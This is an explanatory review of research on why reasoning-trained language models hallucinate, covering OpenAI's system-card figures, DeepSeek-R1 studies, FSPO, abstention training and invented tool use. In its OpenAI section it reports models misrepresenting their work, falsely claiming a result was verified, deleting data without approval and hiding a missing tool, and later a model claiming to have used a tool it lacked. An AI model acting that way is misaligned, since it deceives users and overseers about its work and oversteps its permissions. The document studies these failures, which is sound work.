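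Both gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini reason, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the gap in their errors. A large difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain it either, because their accuracy is close. The main difference is how often they guessed instead of declining to answer, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, though a reasoning model, guessed much less often than o4-mini.

We can't tell from this what made the newer model more cautious. OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models' training differed, and the newer one may have had different data or a different size as well as different rewards. The comparison also covers only two models, tested by their own developer on one kind of question. Even o4-mini's score is uncertain by a few points, since OpenAI reported 20% right and 79% wrong on SimpleQA in April but 24% and 75% in September. That discrepancy is larger than the difference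 in accuracy between the two models, so it is unclear which of them knows more, but it is much smaller than the 49-point gap in their error rates.

SimpleQA doesn't measure whether the newer model lost any skill at mathematics or programming. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI claims that the GPT-5 system as a whole outperforms earlier models on benchmarks. This gives no sign that caution about facts required weaker reasoning, but the claim covers a family of models and may not hold for gpt-5-thinking-mini alone.

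### What OpenAI has reported since

o3 and o4-mini are no longer in production, and OpenAI has continued to release stronger reasoning models. Its published error rates have gone both up and down. Aigazine, a news site, reports figures from a test in which OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to check replies to prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The share of replies with at least one major error was 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. We shouldn't read these much lower figures as a collapse in hallucination since o3, because OpenAI chose PersonQA and SimpleQA to provoke hallucinations, and ordinary conversations contain many easier questions.

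In 2026 OpenAI switched to testing models on a harder set of conversations, in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response, much as o3 made more claims than o1.

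An invented example shows how this can happen. If a model makes 10 claims per response and each has a 5% chance of being false, about 40% of its responses will contain an error, assuming that the errors are independent. If a newer model cuts the chance to 4% but makes 12 claims, about 39% will. Each of the newer model's claims is more likely to be true, but someone who needs the whole response to be right gains almost nothing. In this case, a developer could reduce errors by having the model make fewer claims, without changing its reasoning, though users would also lose some correct claims.

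The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that on another test, AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model but a hallucination rate of 86%.

In July OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on the flagged conversations and was significantly less likely to repeat the error a user had reported. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, claims "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, so it probably didn't come just from longer reasoning.

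These comparisons may make the newer models look better than they are. The set consists of conversations in which an earlier model made a mistake, so a newer model that errs equally often, but on different questions, could score better. OpenAI also warns that error rates on this set are much higher than in everyday use.

OpenAI's models have also continued to invent actions. In one case OpenAI describes, GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it hadn't been. When someone challenged it, the model found that the script had filled in the known result. In simulations of its internal coding work, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without the user's approval, more often than GPT-5.5. It suspects that this was partly because the model was more persistent at the highest reasoning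 settings. Heavy reasoning may therefore contribute to some misconduct, even if it doesn't make a model more likely to invent facts about people.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks selected to elicit dishonest reports. When OpenAI gave the models a task that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both models at maximum reasoning effort, so Astra's improvement did not depend on a lower reasoning setting.

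## DeepSeek-R1 and other open models: what reasoning training does to factual accuracy

OpenAI kept o3's weights private, but DeepSeek released those of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described how it trained the model. R1 started from the same base model as V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, so the two share the same size and pretraining data. They differ in more than reasoning, though, because R1's later training also covered writing, helpfulness and safety.

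### Unsupported details in summaries

In Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, both models summarised the same articles, and a detector called HHEM 2.1 checked whether each article supported its summary. It flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's as unsupported. Vectara also had pairs of general-purpose language models judge the summaries, and ran the same test on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o.

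| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Every judge rated R1 worse than V3, but only HHEM found a large gap. On OpenAI's models the judges disagreed about which was worse.

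HHEM scores each summary from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (fully consistent with the article). The median was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so their typical summaries were about equally faithful. R1's mean was lower (0.82 against V3's 0.92), and its scores varied much more (a standard deviation of 0.23 against 0.06). Vectara suggests that R1 produced many more borderline cases, but some were probably worse than borderline. If R1's other summaries scored around 0.91, the flagged ones would have to average below 0.3 to bring the mean down to 0.82.

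Many of the unsupported details were true. In one example from Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, an article gave only the title of the show *Weekly Idol* and the names of its hosts, and R1's summary called it a South Korean television show. In another, the article reported that police found "plants" in a "grow house", and R1 wrote that they found cannabis. Vectara hypothesizes that R1 is "overhelping", adding facts from its own knowledge to a summary that should contain only information from the article.

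To test this, five people reviewed 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. They judged 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's to be benign, meaning that common sense or general knowledge supported the addition and a reader would accept it. That leaves 13 objectionable summaries from R1 and 12 from V3. We can't turn these counts into overall rates, because the sample included only pairs in which HHEM had flagged exactly one summary. They do suggest that much of the gap comes from true additions, which matter much more to someone who needs a strict summary than to someone worried about false statements.

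Vectara also gave R1's chains of thought to V3 and told it to use them when writing its own summaries. V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara only told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. V3 may have largely ignored R1's reasoning, but the result is evidence against the idea that reasoning about an article makes a summary less faithful. Vectara concluded that reasoning was probably not the main cause and that R1's particular training might be.

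Vectara has a commercial interest because it sells hallucination detection and software that answers questions from a customer's documents, and HHEM is its own detector. Vectara argues in the post that HHEM is better than general-purpose judges. The human reviewers agreed with HHEM on 88% of the R1 summaries they reviewed and 70% of the V3 summaries, and with the simplest language-model judge on 14% and 63%. But HHEM's verdicts determined which summaries the reviewers saw.

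### Facts recalled from memory

R1 does better than V3 when it has to supply the facts itself. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for V3. On TriviaQA, an older and easier set of general-knowledge questions, R1 got 79.0% right and V3 got 76.8%.

R1 may also have given more wrong answers, as o3 did compared with o1. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't separate wrong answers from any questions the grader marked as not attempted.

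*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports accuracy at each stage of development. DeepSeek trained a separate model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone.

| Version | Last training step | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 30.3% | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning the base model on thousands of reasoning examples | 17.8% | 59.0% |
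| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 28.2% | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning the base model afresh on reasoning and general examples | 24.9% | 78.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, helpfulness and safety | 30.1% | 79.8% |

SimpleQA accuracy rose both times DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model, first by ten points and then by five. Reasoning skill and recall of facts therefore mostly rose together. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, however, the final round lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 63.7%. None of these scores separates wrong answers from abstentions, so some of the gains could have come from more guessing.

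### Six pairs of models

Li and Ng (2025) came to a bleaker conclusion in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They compared six pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and one with reasoning training. Two of the pairs were V3 with R1, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In the other four, the reasoning model was a small Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

Li and Ng used three tests and found more hallucination on all of them after reasoning training. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and a language model judges whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA works the same way with 450 questions in Chinese. In the part of HaluEval they used, the model being tested sees a question with two possible answers and has to pick the correct one.

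The table shows two of the pairs, along with GPT-4o and o1, which Li and Ng tested separately. The middle columns give the share of truthful or correct answers, so higher is better.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 6.7% |
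| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% | 9.3% |
| o1 | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% | 79.2% |

Someone who used V3 instead of R1 would get more truthful answers on these tests but solve half as many AIME problems. The tradeoff is larger for the small Qwen model, because it got almost all its skill at AIME problems from distillation. OpenAI's models don't fit this pattern, since o1 is far better at mathematics than GPT-4o and also did better on all three hallucination tests.

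Some of the scores are suspiciously low. HaluEval offers two answers, so a model that chose at random would get about 50%, but the distilled Qwen model got 11.6%. It seems much more likely that the model often failed to give a usable choice, perhaps because it reached its length limit or ignored the required format, than that it picked the wrong answer that often. If so, the test counted some failures to answer properly as hallucinations. The ordinary Qwen model's 38.4% suggests that the problem wasn't limited to reasoning models.

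Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. The most common cause was a mistake in the reasoning. The second most common was that R1 reasoned correctly but gave a different answer. In other cases, R1 worked out what it needed to answer correctly, then kept reasoning and got the answer wrong. These cases show how R1 fails, but a sample of questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong might have shown reasoning correcting errors.

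### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng trace the problem to reinforcement learning that gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. The training software has to estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, from a sample of the model's answers.

Their first proposed cause is that this estimate is noisy on hard questions. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p, and a correct answer produces a weight change g. A wrong answer earns nothing and so produces no change. The average change is then pg, and its variance is

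p(1 − p)‖g‖²

If p is 50%, the standard deviation equals the average. If p is 1%, it is about ten times the average, so training consists of long stretches without any signal and occasional large jumps. The variance shrinks in absolute terms as p gets small, so Li and Ng's description of it as extremely high is true only relative to the average.

The second cause is randomness. A model has to keep trying different answers to find a correct one that it seldom gives. Li and Ng argue that training must therefore keep the model's entropy high, spreading its probability over many possible outputs, and that this makes false statements more likely. However, the survey of reasoning models by Hu and colleagues cites experiments in which entropy collapsed during basic reinforcement learning and the performance gains came from that drop.

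A model can also get stuck if it always gives the same wrong answer to a question. It never gets a reward, so the estimated gradient is zero and nothing pushes it to change. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum. It explains how a confident error could survive training, but the error must have come from somewhere else.

So the theory gives good reasons to expect slow or unstable learning on hard questions, but it doesn't prove that training will add false statements. It also has little bearing on the four distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning and could only have picked up its effects from text that R1 generated.

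### Rewarding factual steps

Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), keeps the reasoning but changes the training reward. It splits the chain of thought into sentences and compares each one with relevant passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with a filler sentence like "Wait". FSPO adds the average of these scores to the usual point for a correct answer.

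FSPO then adjusts the training for each sentence separately. Suppose a model is asked which of two film directors was older and picks the right one after giving a false birth year. Ordinary training makes the whole response more likely, including the false year, while FSPO makes the sentence with the false year less likely and the rest more likely. When the final answer is wrong, FSPO can still encourage any sentences that the passages support.

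Li and Ng trained three small models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that require combining several facts. They used the ordinary reward for the mathematics problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2% | 48.0% | 39.5% | 35.7% | 3.3% |
| The same, after FSPO | 58.4% | 83.0% | 52.0% | 75.5% | 16.7% |
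| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 51.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, after FSPO | 54.0% | 64.7% | 50.0% | 74.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% | 36.7% | 12.2% | 33.1% | 6.7% |
| The same, after FSPO | 41.1% | 67.1% | 42.0% | 68.3% | 13.3% |

All three models became better at mathematics and hallucinated less. Much of the improvement could have come from any kind of training, so Li and Ng also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same questions with a reward for the final answer only. This version did worse than the FSPO version on both MATH-500 and HaluEval. The two versions wrote responses of similar length, so FSPO didn't work by making the model reason less.

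This evidence is limited to three models with at most 8 billion parameters, none of which came close to the 55.5% that the distilled Qwen model scored on AIME. When Li and Ng used 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000, the MATH-500 score fell, so too much factual training may reduce mathematical skill. The method also needs reference passages and a reliable checker. Li and Ng used HHEM 2.1, the Vectara detector, though not to grade the final tests. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a similar idea to small reasoning models and argues that most earlier methods overlook false claims inside the chain of thought.

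### Different training sequences

Yao and colleagues asked whether the answer depends on how a developer trains the model. They made twelve comparisons and grouped them by the reasoning model's training. The table gives the range of accuracy changes for each group, in percentage points.

| Reasoning training | Comparisons | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
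| Reinforcement learning alone | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning alone, mostly distillation | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models trained with both steps improved on both tests. Models trained with only one step mostly got worse, and Yao and colleagues conclude that this partial training increases hallucination.

But the groups had different starting points. The ordinary model had already been through post-training in three of the four comparisons in the first row, and it was a base model in the other eight comparisons. If ordinary post-training lowers factual accuracy, the shortened recipes would look worse than they are. Only one model with the full sequence, GLM-4-Z1-32B, was compared with a base model, and it still gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. R1-Zero also fits poorly with the conclusion about reinforcement learning alone, since it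 matched the finished R1 on SimpleQA. It is far larger than the three models that Yao and colleagues tested, so size may matter.

They then looked for two patterns in the wrong answers. One is flaw repetition, in which a model restates the same bad idea in slightly different words. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of space, and never answered. The other is a mismatch between the chain of thought and the final answer. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model settled on the reference answer, Freddie Keppard, in its chain of thought, but then answered Fred Hager.

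DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with only reinforcement learning, showed repetition in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA answers and a mismatch in 4.6%. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had a longer training recipe, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. Most of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers showed neither problem. Looping without answering is also a different failure from confidently giving a false name, though both lower the score equally.

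Calibration also worsened in three models, though it improved in one. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence, so eight matching answers meant 80% confidence. They then calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 in the GLM model with full training, but grew by 0.042, to 0.156, in DeepMath-Zero. It also grew in two models with fine-tuning alone, by 0.073 in one and by 0.015 in the other, a distilled Qwen model. The Qwen model's final gap was 0.127, so it was still about as well calibrated as the GLM model.

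Yao and colleagues also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. They report that shortened training damaged the signal the probe relies on. But nine of the ten accuracies they give for the probe are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores. This looks like a mistake, so the result needs checking.

Reasoning training doesn't seem to reduce accuracy simply by overwriting facts stored in the weights. If it did, the models whose weights changed most should have lost the most accuracy. But GLM-4-Z1-32B gained accuracy on TriviaQA while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points, even though GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights moved nearly 300 times as far on average.

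### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies partly agree. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were distilled, and Yao and colleagues also found that distillation tends to make models less accurate. The studies conflict directly over R1, which both compared with V3.

The tests measure different things. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test how well a model recalls facts, HaluEval tests how well it chooses between two given answers, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common human misconceptions. So R1 could recall obscure facts better than V3 and still repeat common misconceptions more often.

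The two studies also treat abstention differently. Yao and colleagues count only correct answers, so "I don't know" scores no better than a false answer. On TruthfulQA, Li and Ng count untruthful answers, so declining to answer doesn't count against a model. If V3 declines more often than R1, it would tend to look worse on SimpleQA and better on TruthfulQA, even if the two models have the same factual knowledge. Neither study reports how often its models declined, so this remains a guess. It can't explain the HaluEval results, because there the model has to choose an answer.

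Both studies compare released models, and the review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) cautions that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they couldn't afford to run the full training themselves.

### False claims that training reinforces

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) themselves trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They tested one way that rewarding only the final answer could teach a model falsehoods, rather than repeating either of the earlier studies.

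Researchers trained models on factual questions and collected false claims from the chains of thought that led to correct, rewarded answers. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question whose options were all false, and tracked how often the model picked its own earlier claim. After training rewarded a response containing the claim, the model picked it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false claims from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions.

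Whether the model had retracted the claim before answering made almost no difference. Training rewards the entire response, so it also makes sentences that the model wrote and then rejected more likely. Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above", which was then the right choice. After the false claim had been rewarded, models chose that option 7.23 percentage points less often on average.

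The models also got more of the separate test questions right, so accuracy alone would have made the training look successful. But a model that picks a false claim from a list may not state it unprompted, and another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, labeled which claims were false. The training also used factual questions, so the result may not apply to training on mathematics alone.

One remedy would be to penalise every false sentence, much as FSPO does. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that this could discourage a model from proposing, testing and rejecting ideas, which is a large part of why reasoning is useful in mathematics and programming.

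## Questions with no answer: how maths training weakens "I don't know"

A model can also make up information that no amount of knowledge would supply, such as a number missing from the question. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of Jenny, who gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself. The question is how many slices remain, but the problem doesn't include the original number. If the pizza had n slices, the answer is 5n/12 − 2, which is 3 for a pizza cut into 12 and 8 for one cut into 24. A model that assumes 12 slices and answers 3 has done the arithmetic correctly but made up the original number of slices.

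### Why the reward favours an answer

*Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) points out that most reinforcement learning for reasoning assumes every problem can be solved and gives no reward for declining. Suppose a model tries a solvable problem eight times, getting it right three times, getting it wrong four times and saying "I don't know" once. A right answer gets one point and anything else gets none. A common training method compares each response's reward with the group's average, which here is 3/8. The right answers are 5/8 above the average, so training makes them more likely. The wrong answers and the abstention are all 3/8 below it, so training makes them less likely. But the seven attempts averaged 3/7 of a point and declining got nothing, so over many problems the model learns to attempt an answer.

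Problems that the model can't solve don't correct this, because the model doesn't change when all eight attempts fail equally. The training also includes no problems where attempting an answer is a mistake, so nothing in it limits the habit to solvable problems.

### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues call the resulting loss of refusals a hallucination tax. To measure it, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems so that they had no answer. The model could delete a condition, make one vague, add an unrealistic one, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. In a problem about subsets, it replaced the numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers". In another rewritten problem, a clock's hands form an angle at 2:15 and the solver has to find "the previous angle".

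Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and accepted about 87% of those by o3-mini. So roughly one in eight of the training problems meant to be unanswerable may have had an answer or some other flaw. For testing, the researchers used 246 rewrites that people had verified, along with unanswerable word problems from an older collection called UMWP.

They then trained four small Qwen and Llama models on ordinary competition problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, all four declined less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. It already answered most of them before training, so the training worsened an existing weakness.

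Shi and colleagues repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Each cell in the table gives the result after ordinary training, then the result after training on this mixture. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | Declined, UMWP | Right, GSM8K | Right, MATH-500 | Right, AMC 2023 |
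|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models went from almost never declining to declining about four times in five, and lost between zero and eight points on the answerable tests shown. Some of the losses on AMC 2023, a small test, may have little to do with learning to decline, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly learned to and still lost ten points on it. For the answerable problems, Shi and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the models got worse at mathematics or declined problems they could have solved.

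Accuracy fell more when unanswerable problems made up a larger share of the training set. When they made up half of it, average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model, but barely changed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B declined to answer about 90% of the unanswerable questions only once their share reached 30%, and its accuracy held steady at that share.

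All these models went through reasoning training. In three of them, changing a tenth of the training problems restored most refusals, which suggests that models refuse less mainly because of what the training set leaves out, and only incidentally because they learn to reason.

### Beyond mathematics

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some leave out necessary context, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, have an unclear meaning, depend on recent events or concern things nobody knows. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of existing test questions. They counted a response as abstention if it expressed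 uncertainty or pointed out the problem. A small Llama model classified the responses, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The study tested 20 models and found that size made almost no difference to abstention. It also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from: DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, although s1.1 answered more of the solvable problems correctly than the model it was built from.

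Both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning text, so comparing these pairs doesn't directly test the effect of training with a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly with Tülu 3, a Llama-based model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly rose during fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Unlike most comparisons of released models, this one changes only one stage of training.

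The reward is only part of the explanation. On questions with missing context, Tülu's abstention rate had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples contained too few such questions.

They also varied how long s1.1 could think, interrupting it after 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). With more thinking, it answered more solvable problems correctly. It abstained about as often on GSM8K questions with missing context, and less often on UMWP. The distilled Llama model behaved similarly, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Each model's weights stayed the same, so a longer chain of thought seems to have contributed to the false answers in the two open models. A model interrupted early may abstain more partly because it has had less time to settle on an answer.

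A system prompt (a standing instruction the model receives before the user's question) made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without causing many unnecessary refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but it is much cheaper for a developer than retraining and doesn't reduce the model's ability to reason.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

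The chains of thought in AbstentionBench often contained doubts that were missing from the final answers. Gu and colleagues measured this gap in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. On questions with insufficient information, the model detected the problem 45% of the time but abstained only 19% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

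More reasoning skill would not obviously help a model that has already noticed that a question lacks necessary information, and the model might do better to stop there. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The models they examined identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued.

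Their reward, called SURE, is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly abstains, and 0 otherwise. The chain has n sentences, and k is the position of the first one that another language model labels as mentioning missing information. If there is no such sentence, the last term is zero.

Suppose a model working on the pizza problem notices the missing number in sentence 10. It scores about 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12 and abstains, 0.625 if it continues to sentence 40 and then abstains, and 0.125 if it continues to sentence 40 and answers "3 slices". A model that never noticed the gap and answered "3 slices" would score 0.5, so the formula gives the lowest score to a model that notices the problem and answers anyway. It does not penalise a long solution that never mentions missing information.

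Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three reasoning models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They used word problems with one number removed, ordinary GSM8K problems and questions from AbstentionBench. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. For comparison, they trained each model with the outcome reward a alone, and with that reward minus a small penalty for each token beyond a minimum length. The table averages the four models, and its accuracy column covers only answerable questions.

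| Training reward | Tokens in chain, unanswerable | Tokens in chain, answerable | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Outcome only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Outcome minus length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

All three rewards increased abstention. SURE's average gain was 14.7%, according to the abstract. The results section reports a gain of 17.5 points, but that figure may cover all three rewards.

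Shorter reasoning doesn't appear to be the main cause. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' AbstentionBench results for the 4-billion-parameter models, which exclude subjective questions and false premises, the original models abstained on 69% of unanswerable questions. SURE raised this to 77%, the length penalty to 84%, and the outcome reward alone to 85%. The outcome reward produced the largest gain even though it had barely shortened the reasoning chains. All three methods give credit for a justified "I don't know".

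### Was skill lost, or only text?

SURE seems mostly to have removed unnecessary text. It cut the chains by 44% on average, but accuracy on answerable questions fell only one point more than with the outcome reward, which left the chains about as long as before. Tsvilodub and colleagues also report that performance held up on other reasoning tests. The trained models could still write longer chains when told that a task was very important and needed detailed reasoning.

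The plain length penalty did more harm. It cut about three quarters of the text on answerable questions, and accuracy fell by nine points, which suggests that some of that text had helped the model answer correctly.

Two other results suggest that SURE has larger drawbacks. On a held-out set, a Qwen model trained with it had an over-abstention rate of 18%, meaning it often declined to answer when it should have. An appendix also shows that the three smaller models answered 92% to 95% of GSM8K problems correctly partway through training, but only 72% to 76% at the end. If both sets of scores come from the same questions, the drop is about 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of three. However, the final scores may cover a different mix of questions.

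Gu and colleagues used a stricter method, Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model must first decide whether a problem is answerable and stop at once if it isn't. A small length term in the reward favours shorter reasoning when the model has failed to abstain and longer reasoning when it has failed to solve an answerable problem. The distilled Qwen model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 89%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 91.8% to 86.8%.

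That model now declined 7.6% of the solvable problems, having previously attempted them all. It got about 94% of those it attempted right, slightly more than before. The five-point loss therefore looks like excessive caution rather than weaker problem-solving. A simpler version of the training, without the opening decision, also did not reduce performance on harder mathematics. Given eight tries at each of 450 problems, one model solved two more than before and another solved five more.

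Interrupting an existing model's reasoning is less promising. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried a method that monitors a model's internal activity, stops its reasoning when the question seems unanswerable, and tells it to abstain. Qwen3-4B's abstention rate was 79% with or without the method, and its over-abstention rate with the method was 33%.

### From missing premises to missing facts

Only part of this applies to factual errors such as false birthdays. A model has the same incentive to guess whether it lacks the number of slices in a maths problem or a person's date of birth. The fall in abstention after maths training is therefore a reason to expect more guessing about facts too, which is consistent with o3 declining far fewer PersonQA questions than o1.

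A model can tell in a few steps of reasoning that the pizza problem is missing a number, because everything it needs to see this is in the problem. But a question about someone's birthday looks the same whether or not the model has learned the date, so the model has to judge its own memory to decline at the right times. The request for the time in Park Forest Village is closer to the pizza problem, because a model can check whether it has a clock.

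Shi and colleagues found that their training carried over to factual questions. After training on unanswerable maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the questions in a set called SelfAware, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But nobody can answer these questions, such as where all aliens are located, and a model can often recognise them from the wording. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware, and the other tests would not have revealed the problem because all their answerable questions were in mathematics.

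In AbstentionBench, models did best on questions whose answers nobody knows, and some were nearly perfect on one such dataset. But on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, which are closer to ordinary factual errors, the more accurate models tended to abstain less. Recognising that a question has no answer is evidently a different skill from recognising that one's own answer is wrong. The experiments with shorter reasoning mainly trained the first skill, which is another reason for caution.

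## Missing tools: an experiment that raises reasoning step by step

Most of the comparisons so far are between finished models, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference in false answers. Yin and colleagues trained one model to reason and measured its hallucinations about tools it didn't have as the training went on. They released the study in October 2025 and added a more careful comparison in a version published in July 2026.

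### What counts as an invented tool

A language model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names a function and gives its inputs. A program outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The developer normally lists the available functions in the system prompt, but a model can still call a function that isn't on the list, or make up the result itself.

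Yin and colleagues' test, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools, with two requests for each. In the no-tool condition, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. When asked to use get_restaurant_address to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA. In the distractor condition, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory.

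DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses. It counted a hallucination if the tested model claimed to have the missing tool, tried to call it, or simply answered the question. The rates are shares of all responses. No request can be fulfilled, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. For this reason, the researchers separately measured how well the models used tools.

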